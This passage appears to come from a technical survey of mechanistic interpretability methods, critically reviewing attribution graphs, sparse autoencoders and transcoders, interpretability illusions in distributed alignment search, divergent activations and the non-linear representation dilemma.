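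Attribution graphs are hypotheses, which Ameisen and colleagues tested by changing features in the original model. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

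Across many pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. A stricter test compared the effects of the same change on the local replacement model and on the original model, much as the central condition of causal abstraction requires. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged a good deal over further layers.

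The method fails on some prompts. Given a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified that option, because that step depends on attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. For a scrambled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Shi and colleagues note that the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

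### What a set of name features leaves out

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) measured how much of an activation vector a set of interpreted features covers. The study has five stages: stating hypotheses, extracting features, intervening on them, changing the prompts, and using the features as monitors. It uses GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task from the previous section, where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once.

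The SAE had 1,024 features and described activations in the tenth of the model's 12 layers, at the last token. Munigety looked for features that are active when a particular name is the right answer but not when it is the repeated name, and kept fifteen. The table shows the share of variance (the R² of the earlier section) that different sets of features explained:

| Features used in the reconstruction | Variance explained |
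|---|---|
| Strongest feature on each prompt | 25% |
| Strongest ten on each prompt | 84% |
| Strongest twenty on each prompt | 95% |
| Ten most name-selective features | 21.2% |
| All fifteen name-selective features | 30.7% |
| Full SAE | 99.7% |

Munigety correctly concludes that the interpreted features capture a minority of what the activation encodes, but the comparison with 84% for the ten strongest features is uneven. Those ten are chosen separately for each prompt, so all of them are active, whereas the fifteen name features are fixed, and most are nearly inactive on any given prompt because each responds mainly to one name. The name features' 30.7% therefore comes mostly from one or two active features per prompt, which is a lot given that the strongest single feature explains 25%.

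The ablation results need a similar correction. Removing one name feature reduced the model's preference for that name by an average of 0.67, from a baseline of about 3.7, and hardly affected prompts with other names. Removing all fifteen name features left the model correct on 98% of prompts. Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways, which may be right, but only one or two of the removed features mattered on each prompt.

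The results on reworded prompts are more worrying. When Munigety changed the sentence to the form "it was John who handed a book to", the name features still responded strongly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A feature can therefore still detect a name well while its influence on the answer changes. For names outside the training data, different features responded most strongly.

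Munigety also found that more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56 across only ten features. A correlation that strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

### Structure in the errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's activations with their SAE reconstructions changed its predictions more than random changes of the same size did. SAE errors therefore fall disproportionately in directions that affect the model's predictions.

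Engels and colleagues then showed that the errors are partly predictable. Shi and colleagues reported that a linear function of the original activations predicted the error vector with an average R² of 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the dictionary, and its squared length with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones.

For one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance to a curve, where n is the number of features:

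unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^−0.317

The curve gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. This floor is extrapolated from one family of dictionaries, so another method might do better. One possible cause, which Shi and colleagues discuss, is that part of the activity isn't sparse. A feature active on nearly every input incurs the sparsity penalty each time, so training can reduce the loss by leaving that feature in the error.

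### The case for dictionaries and the objections to it

The main advantage of dictionaries is that they can reveal features nobody thought to look for. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries of up to 33.5 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, including features that seem to respond to deception, flattery and insecure code. Fixing some of these at high values changed the model's output in line with their descriptions, although the published examples were chosen from cases that worked. In another experiment, adding harmful intent to 129 two-choice questions cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 100% to 48%, and suppressing a single refusal feature brought it back to 93%.

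Anthropic released free software for building attribution graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions of the methods by researchers from five organisations.

Critics object that the training objective can create features that don't match the network's own. Suppose one feature marks words that start with S and another marks the word "short". Their directions are perpendicular, and each has a value of 1 on "short". Representing "short" with both features incurs a penalty of 2, while a single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short", a problem known as absorption. Shi and colleagues report this case in Gemma-2-2B, where removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference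 for the letter S and removing any other feature had little effect.

Explanations also depend on the size of the dictionary, since larger dictionaries gave more specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They group related features by hand, which makes graphs readable but means that the explanation also depends on how they choose the groups.

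Even random directions can score well. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers fixed part of an SAE at its random starting values, or kept its directions close to them, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a common measure of how well descriptions predict a feature's activity, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. But they were much worse at controlling GPT-2's answers on the name task, so the objection is stronger against the easy measures than against dictionaries in general.

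The most serious recent challenge comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which examined 13 published transcoders and found that many features are near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma models, these copies made up 6 to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but accounted for 58 to 83% of all feature activations.

The remaining features looked less trustworthy. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, differing only in their random starting values. Only about 22,000 features appeared in both, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. They also compared how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 with either all features or only the neuron copies, and 0.05 with only the others.

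Replacing the MLP with only its most active neurons, plus a small trained correction, also gave predictions closer to the original model's than replacing it with transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the activations more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use a correction, had found neurons worse on both measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that, in some settings, circuits of neurons can be as small and faithful as circuits of learned features. The gap that Marks and colleagues reported, 100 nodes against 1,500 neurons, therefore depends partly on the method used to find the circuits.

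These criticisms have reasonable replies. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, transcoders had a feature whose strongest example contained the phrase, while single neurons almost never did. In one case, transcoders combined two to four neurons, each with several meanings, into cleaner features for "red". Features can also be more stable than the million-feature result suggests. Shi and colleagues cite a small SAE in which 94% of features reappeared in a second training run, and another study in which the unstable features changed between runs but the subspaces containing them stayed the same. The subspace, which is the unit of explanation in DAS, may therefore be a better unit than the individual feature.

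Given these results, I would use dictionaries to suggest hypotheses and then test them with interventions on the original network. The main objections do not apply to a feature that also appears in a second training run and whose removal has the predicted effect on new prompts.

### Discovering the algorithm as well as the features

A dictionary supplies features but no algorithm, so someone still has to group the features and say what they compute. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, published in June 2026, proposes a way to learn a complete high-level model from the activations. The method assumes that the connections between neurons are low-rank, so a few hidden factors can account for all of them. Each factor summarises some neurons, and that summary feeds into others.

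The thirteen-neuron network for hierarchical equality fits this assumption. G1 and G2 both feed K1, K2 and K3, while G3 and G4 both feed K1, K2 and K4. Two factors account for all twelve connections:

- d1 = G1 + G2, which affects K1, K2 and K3.
- d2 = G3 + G4, which affects K1, K2 and K4.

These are the differences that encode B1 and B2, so in this network the factors between the hidden layers are the algorithm's variables. Unlike constructive abstraction, the method lets factors share neurons, as d1 and d2 share K1 and K2.

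The paper proves that if the connections really pass through such factors, a model built from the factors alone is a causal abstraction of the network. A second proof, about finding the factors, assumes that each has "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that only that factor affects. In the example, G1 feeds only d1, and only d1 affects K3. Under this assumption, there is only one way to divide the connections among the given number of factors, apart from their order. The factors' values remain ambiguous, because a factor that stores True as 1 works as well as one that stores it as 5. Further assumptions, such as linear rules, reduce this ambiguity to a change of scale and starting point.

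These guarantees require knowing the number of factors in advance. They also fit ordinary trained networks only loosely, because nearly every neuron has some connection to every neuron in the next layer. A useful pattern appears only if the method treats weak connections as absent.

On artificial data with known factors and at least partly linear rules, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. The researchers also trained five small networks to tell whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6, and looked for three factors in their 96 hidden neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number is even. On a measure that also captures nonlinear relationships, the match was 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7.

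The result for even numbers is encouraging, but the other two do not show that the method recovered the expected algorithm. Evenness alone has a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6, so much of the 0.55 could come from a factor unrelated to divisibility by 3. The networks may also use a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. Swapping the factors' values between inputs would help settle this, but the paper leaves that to future work.

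## Swaps that work for the wrong reason

A swap can change a network's answer exactly as an algorithm predicts, even though the network doesn't normally use the swapped direction to reach its answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described one way this happens and called it an interpretability illusion. Several developers of DAS disputed that name, and later studies found similar problems well beyond the original case.

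### Two ineffective directions that work together

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first outputs 1 when some variable is True and −1 when it is False, but the neuron's output doesn't affect later layers. The second would change the network's answer if it became active, but outputs 0 on every real input. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

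The base input has activations (−1, 0) and the source has (1, 0). Their difference, (2, 0), has a component of √2 along the direction (1, 1)/√2. Swapping along that direction therefore adds (1, 1) to the base, which changes the activations to (0, 1) and switches on the dormant neuron.

| What we swap | Activations afterwards | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | No, because later layers ignore neuron 1 |
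| Neuron 2 | (−1, 0) | No, because nothing has changed |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | No |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | Neuron 2 moves the opposite way |

The tilted direction picks up the difference in neuron 1's activation between the inputs and transfers half of it to neuron 2. For a direction at angle α to neuron 1, the activation of neuron 2 changes by 2 × cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45°. So if nothing easier is available, a search that rewards changes in the answer will end up with an equal mixture of the two neurons.

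One could also read the table as showing that the layer represents the variable twice and that the two representations always cancel out. The swaps along the two diagonals push neuron 2 in opposite directions, and their effects add up to zero.

### The evidence from GPT-2

MLPs contain many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the MLP's output.

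Makelov and colleagues used the John and Mary task. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. The researchers used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the names in this MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The names, objects, places and sentence template were not in the DAS training data.

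| Activations swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

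A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the entire MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. Its "disconnected part" is only approximate, because every direction there can affect some later component, so the researchers removed the part that three of the name-copying heads could not read.

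The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. DAS still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. Whether such a direction exists therefore depends less on what the MLP has learned than on the MLP's position between components that exchange a signal. Using more dimensions didn't solve the problem either. Swapping a subspace of 100 directions in the MLP reduced the preference by 62%, but by only 17% when the researchers split each direction into its connected and disconnected parts and swapped the two separately.

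In a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT2-XL, the researchers used DAS to find single directions in MLPs that could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the whole MLP.

ROME edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output weights. Earlier work found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention stops working without its disconnected part. An edit can therefore create a new route to the answer, which may explain why it works in such layers, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the old fact.

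### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these results reflect the geometry of distributed representations. Real inputs vary in many directions, and this variation need not avoid the directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation will usually have a disconnected part.

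One example is a network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It copies an input x into three neurons as (x, 0, x), then outputs the third neuron plus twice the second, which is x again. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping in the third neuron's value from the source changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead sets the neurons to (3, 2, 1). The output is also 5, but the change comes through the second neuron, which is normally always 0.

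Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third neuron, which everyone accepts as a faithful location. Its direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with this vector gives 1.8. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test rejects a good direction.

That figure depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescale what remains to length 1, and the swap then gives 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the mismatch worse, but here it removes the mismatch. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because both remainders point the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one does. Neither version of the test separates the two directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test isn't enough on its own.

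They also point out that the network can be seen as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the three neurons makes the "illusory" direction look like the faithful one. They reply that in a language model such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, even though different components seem to have different functions. They also think it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of meaningful representations that cancel almost exactly. The experiment with random weights strengthens their case, because those weights contained nothing learned about names.

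The reply also disputes the evidence. An IIA of 4.2% is a failure by the usual standard of causal abstraction, and Wu and colleagues' own run gave about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They warn that preference can fall by half without changing behaviour, for example when the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 started from odds of roughly 27 to 1, and a 46.7% drop in preference would bring them to about 6 to 1. This is a large effect for one component, but not enough to support the claim that the MLP encodes the order of the names.

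Their criticism of the second experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it may do no more than return the source's answer, and nothing suggests it would work for other facts.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is meant to show. A dormant route is a real discovery if the aim is to show that someone can control the answer by changing a direction, but the successful swap is misleading if it is taken as evidence that the network normally uses that direction.

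### Activations the network never produces

The swap from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) produced activations that no input produces, which is common. Suppose a layer's activations fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that for any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates, some swaps of this kind land outside the shape. The paper also reports such divergence in language models after three interventions: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping subspaces found by Boundless DAS.

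Divergence from natural activations is harmless to most claims if it doesn't affect later layers. For instance, if later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive, an unusual combination of positive values has no effect. The divergence is misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues give an example with three neurons, in which the network outputs A if any of them is active and B otherwise. The first two neurons detect natural inputs of class A, while the third is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes changes the output from B to A for both class-B inputs, so the intervention appears to succeed every time. It activates the first neuron for one of these inputs, as intended, but only the third neuron for the other.

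Grant and colleagues add a loss term to distributed alignment search. For each swap, it averages natural activations that have the intended values of all the variables, and penalises the difference between the swapped activations and this average. In the Alpaca price task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with only a version of the penalty cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes outside their training set. Grant and colleagues stress that less divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

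In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well researchers can detect such pathways. They added artificial ones to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful swaps had depended on them.

DAS often found the planted pathways. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the pathways. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen made the pathways powerful, so these figures show what optimisation can find, not how often such pathways occur naturally in models.

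In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activity in the layers after the swap cut the share of successes that relied on the pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5% on the "he" or "she" task. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS was barred from using the directions that normally carry the variable, the penalty made false successes rarer, but nearly all remaining successes were still false.

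### Checks, in order

One way to test a swap is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, rescale the rest to length 1, and repeat the swap. For an MLP, the output weights determine the removed part exactly. It also helps to check which part varies with the variable. In GPT-2, the disconnected part of the MLP direction distinguished the two name orders much better than the part that could affect the answer. Makelov and colleagues also checked the source of the direction in the residual stream, and found that the heads known to signal name order were the only components whose contribution to it depended on that order.

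One check is to compare the result with a swap of the whole layer. The base and source should differ only in the variable under test. If they differ in two variables, such as B1 and B2, the changes can cancel out and make a good direction look suspicious.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, because every update at a given token passes through it. But one token's vector is not a bottleneck for the whole model, since later layers also use information from the other tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at 18,221 places in the residual streams of six small models, and at 16,489 of them swapping the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole vector. At the verb of a film review, in layer 10 of one model, swapping the whole vector had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while swapping only the learned direction had 86%. Nearly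 all of this excess disappeared when they held the attention patterns fixed.

One proposal is to measure the whole-vector swap both alone and together with another part of the sentence, in case the vector matters only in combination. At 4,300 places, swapping the learned direction had an effect, but swapping the whole vector had no significant positive effect even in its best combination. Most of the learned direction's effects at these places were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

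**Distance from normal activations is worth measuring, including in later layers.** Distance at the site of the swap is easy to compute but can mislead. Two common measures are the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local surface of natural activations. In Liu and Chen's models, these scored 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying false successes on the "he" or "she" task, where 0.5 is chance. False successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small push was enough to trigger a planted pathway.

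Existing uses of distance therefore need care. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags swapped activations beyond a distance of 2 and calls them pernicious if their effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. This rule would miss a hidden pathway triggered by a nearby activation. The distance also grows with the number of dimensions, so an ordinary activation in a 100-dimensional component would typically score about 10 and be flagged. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. This suggests they were not grossly disrupted, but activations from different natural trials also usually had a similarity of 0.997 or more, so the measure can't distinguish much.

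Liu and Chen instead force later neurons to stay within the range they show on natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the effect disappears. This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

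In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions it would normally use. About 30% of its few successes on subject-verb agreement then looked suspicious, but the model had no planted pathways, so they couldn't confirm that the mechanism was wrong. The low figures also don't rule out false successes from unusual combinations, because the same measure detected at most 2.6% of those in the planted models.

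**Testing on held-out inputs** reveals directions that fit only their training examples, which is the main worry about the experiment with facts. It misses hidden pathways that work for every input. For example, the MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect on new names and a new template, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess effects of learned directions persisted on new prompts.

The new inputs should also vary the context. Grant and colleagues extend their three-neuron example by adding a context value that feeds into the final step. The same intervention gives the intended answer, A, when that value is below 0.75 and an unrelated answer, C, when it is higher. Without the intervention, no context value below 1 would produce C.

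## Why an unrestricted alignment can fit almost any algorithm

A rotation can find a pathway that a network doesn't normally use. Worse, a more flexible alignment map can carry out the algorithm itself, so that the network contributes almost nothing to the computation. The theory allows this because it requires only that the map be invertible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without further restrictions on the map, nearly any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it.

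### The theorem

The theorem covers interventions that copy values from runs on real inputs, including runs that already contain such copies. It says that some invertible map, applied to each layer separately, makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network for all of these interventions. The IIA would then be 100%. There are five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of arbitrary real numbers.
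2. Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that makes it the network's clear first choice.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory when a language model has a very large vocabulary, though in practice models seem able to produce every token.

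### How the proof works

Suppose each of the four objects in hierarchical equality is 0 or 1, so there are 16 inputs. Suppose also that a layer of two neurons gives each input a different activation vector. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading their objects as a binary number. The alignment map replaces the activation vector of input n with the pair (n, n). We can undo this step because each number belongs to only one input.

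The first coordinate now identifies the whole input, so we can read any variable from it. We let it stand for B1 and treat the second coordinate as the spare one. The base (1, 1, 0, 1) is input 13 and becomes (13, 13), while the source (1, 0, 0, 0) is input 8 and becomes (8, 8). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (8, 13).

No input produces (8, 13), so we can still choose which activation vector it stands for. We can identify the two inputs involved from the pair and work out the algorithm's answer, which we found earlier to be "same" for this swap. We therefore let (8, 13) stand for an unused activation vector that makes the later layers output "same". Such a vector exists by the third assumption.

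Only 16 of the 256 possible pairs of numbers come from ordinary runs, and we can fill in the other 240 in the same way. The alignment map then contains a table of the algorithm's answers. The network only needs a different activation vector for each input and some vectors that produce each answer.

To fit another algorithm, we only need to change the entries in the table. When the objects are 0 or 1, the right answer is "same" whenever the number of 1s is even, so it doesn't matter how we pair the objects. A second algorithm could check whether the first and third objects match, and compare the result with whether the second and fourth match. For the swap above, it predicts "different", because the source's first and third objects differ while the base's second and fourth are equal. If we let (8, 13) stand for a vector that produces "different", and adjust the other entries too, the second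 algorithm also scores 100%.

The full proof builds such a map layer by layer for infinitely many inputs. An unused vector is always available, because swaps can reach only countably many states, while uncountably many activation vectors produce each answer.

### A network that resists

The thirteen-neuron network violates the second assumption, so the rival algorithm does not fit it. The network's first hidden layer has the same activations, all zero, for (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The first and third objects match in the first input but differ in the second. The rival algorithm therefore predicts different results from two swaps that are physically identical, and at least one prediction must be wrong.

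The activations in this layer determine the rival's prediction only if both pairs are mismatched in both the base and the source, which happens in one sixteenth of swaps. In all other swaps, the two answers are equally likely. So no alignment map for this layer, however complicated, could score more than 1/16 + 15/16 × 1/2, or about 53%.

If a network discards information, some algorithms cannot fit it under any map. This does little to narrow down the algorithms that fit a language model if, as Sutter and colleagues argue, its layers preserve nearly all of the input.

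### What learned maps can fit

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can, using three kinds of map. With the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, they searched for the best group of neurons. The linear map is the rotation used in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which becomes more flexible with more or wider layers.

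The first experiment used hierarchical equality, where each object was a list of four random numbers and the network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. The maps were trained on 1.28 million swaps and tested on 10,000 new ones. With linear maps, the scores for B1 and B2 fell sharply by the third layer, much as in the original DAS experiments. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so the differences between layers that had seemed to show where the network stores the two equalities disappeared.

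Even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer in the best of five runs.

The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task, but the 16-input example suggests why it can happen. The network's own answer matters only when the base and source are the same input, because the swap then changes nothing and the map and its inverse cancel out. Even if the network answered all 16 inputs wrongly, a map could still fit the other 240 of the 256 swaps, for an IIA of 94%. With random real numbers as inputs, the base and source are almost never identical.

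Every map failed on one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and makes all the comparisons later. Its score stayed near 50%, about what a useless swap would get. Even on the 1.28 million swaps used for training, the non-linear map scored no higher than 55%. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it scored above 99% on those same swaps, so it could memorise a small table but not a large one.

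The information was probably still in the network, since 1.28 million sampled inputs all had different activations. But inputs with the same values of B1 and B2 had become very hard to tell apart. In the third layer, the closest two had activations about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest two that differed in B1 or B2. So a trained network may satisfy the theorem's assumptions and still make most of the possible maps too intricate to learn.

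### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

The clearest evidence comes from networks whose algorithm was known in advance. Their task was to compare three pairs of objects. If e1, e2 and e3 record whether each pair matches, the answer is True when "e1 and e2" or "e2 and e3" is true. One algorithm stores those two combinations. Another stores e2 and "e1 or e3", and returns True when both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer, by the distributive law of logic.

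Sutter and colleagues trained one network to encode the variables of the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to encode those of the second. They then froze the networks and tested both algorithms on each. These are the approximate IIA scores in that layer:

| Variables the network learned to encode | Algorithm tested | Identity and linear maps | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "e1 and e2", "e2 and e3" | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
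| "e1 and e2", "e2 and e3" | The other | 0.75 | Nearly 1.00 |
| e2, "e1 or e3" | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| e2, "e1 or e3" | The other | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The simpler maps identified the right algorithm for both networks. With the non-linear map, both algorithms scored perfectly on both networks, so the scores didn't show which algorithm each network used.

### Language models before and after training

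The same thing happened with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, which involves two names, and the algorithm had a single variable for whether the names repeat in the same order or in reverse. Only the two largest models learn this task, yet a non-linear map reached near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. It did somewhat worse on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, perhaps because their activations had become less varied.

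Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training, where it began to get the task right at around step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including step zero, before any training. Versions with one or two layers reached a near-perfect fit only later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

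The result isn't completely robust. In a repeat of the experiment on five training runs of the same model, the search found no good alignment for one run that had learned the task, possibly because the search hadn't been tuned enough. But a method that usually gives a perfect score to a model with random weights can't show that a trained model has learned anything.

The non-linear representation dilemma is the problem of choosing which alignment maps to allow. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network encodes in some other way, but if we allow any map, a perfect score is almost no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

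### An old argument about rocks and computers

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. If the object's successive states only have to correspond to those of the computation, then even a rock warming in the sun would count as computing, because it also passes through a series of states. For a computation that goes from A to B and back to A, we can label the rock's first state A, its second B and its third A. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the best-known arguments of this kind, called triviality arguments, to Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992).

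David Chalmers answered that an object implements a computation only if each component of the computation's state corresponds to its own part of the object, and the causal relations among those parts match those among the components. The labels on the rock fail this test because they describe a single history and imply nothing about what would have happened if one part had been different.

Constructive abstraction has much the same requirements, and Sutter and colleagues' maps meet them, since every variable gets its own coordinate and the predictions hold for every permitted swap. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones. It is narrower in that it applies only to networks that already solve the task, but it shows that requiring separate parts achieves little if we may define the parts however we like. Chalmers's answer works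 for the thirteen-neuron network, where the parts are groups of neurons chosen without reference to a table of desired answers.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the conclusion. They allow any invertible translation when deciding whether a network implements an algorithm, even for the circuit that never compares the second pair by itself. They argue that such a translation offers everything that a causal account of one fixed behaviour could provide. We can use it to control the system one variable at a time and to work out what would happen if a variable had a different value.

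They argue that not every implementation explains something. Researchers see only a sample of a system's behaviour, often want to know how it will change with further training, and seldom have an exact definition of the task. A good explanation should therefore predict behaviour in new circumstances. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by working out B1 and B2, we can expect the child to compare pairs of arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. A translation that has little to do with how the system works would not support this kind of prediction.

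They also find it reassuring that the maps were hard to learn, and write that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn them. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but the reversible networks learned the maps well for the other two algorithms on hierarchical equality and for the language models.

The best support for their proposal is an experiment with new names. In the main language-model tests, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. In the main tests, the map for the untrained model had presumably learned facts about particular names.

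Testing on new inputs doesn't always expose a bad explanation, however. In the equality task, every test input was a fresh list of random numbers, and the untrained networks still scored over 80%. A flexible map can apparently learn a general rule for comparing objects, in which case the success on new inputs comes from the map rather than the network.

If an explanation has to predict the network's ordinary answers, we can reject the explanation of an untrained network at once, because it predicts correct answers that the network doesn't give. But the two algorithms for three pairs of objects always give the same ordinary answers, so to choose between them we would need other evidence, such as which mistakes appear after the network is damaged or trained further. The proposal is a sensible statement of what explanations are for, but whether it can rule out an explanation depends mostly on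 which new circumstances we choose.

### Linear maps, or a price on complexity

Restricting the map is the more common response. The results above make a fair case for linear maps, which distinguished the two known algorithms and followed the language model's progress. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that later layers can easily read a linear code, and that they know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Small recurrent networks with "onion" representations do, and a linear map would miss those representations.

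With linear maps, IIA was sometimes higher than the language model's accuracy, which suggests that linear maps too can learn part of a task. Boundless DAS also reached a misleadingly high score on the version of Alpaca with random weights.

The alternative is to allow any map but penalise complexity. On the largest Pythia model, this would count in favour of the trained version, since a simpler map was enough. Penalising complexity also fits with evidence that networks which generalise well tend to find compact solutions. The difficulty is deciding how large the penalty should be. If one map scores 90% and another with four more layers scores 99%, the theory gives no way to decide which is better.

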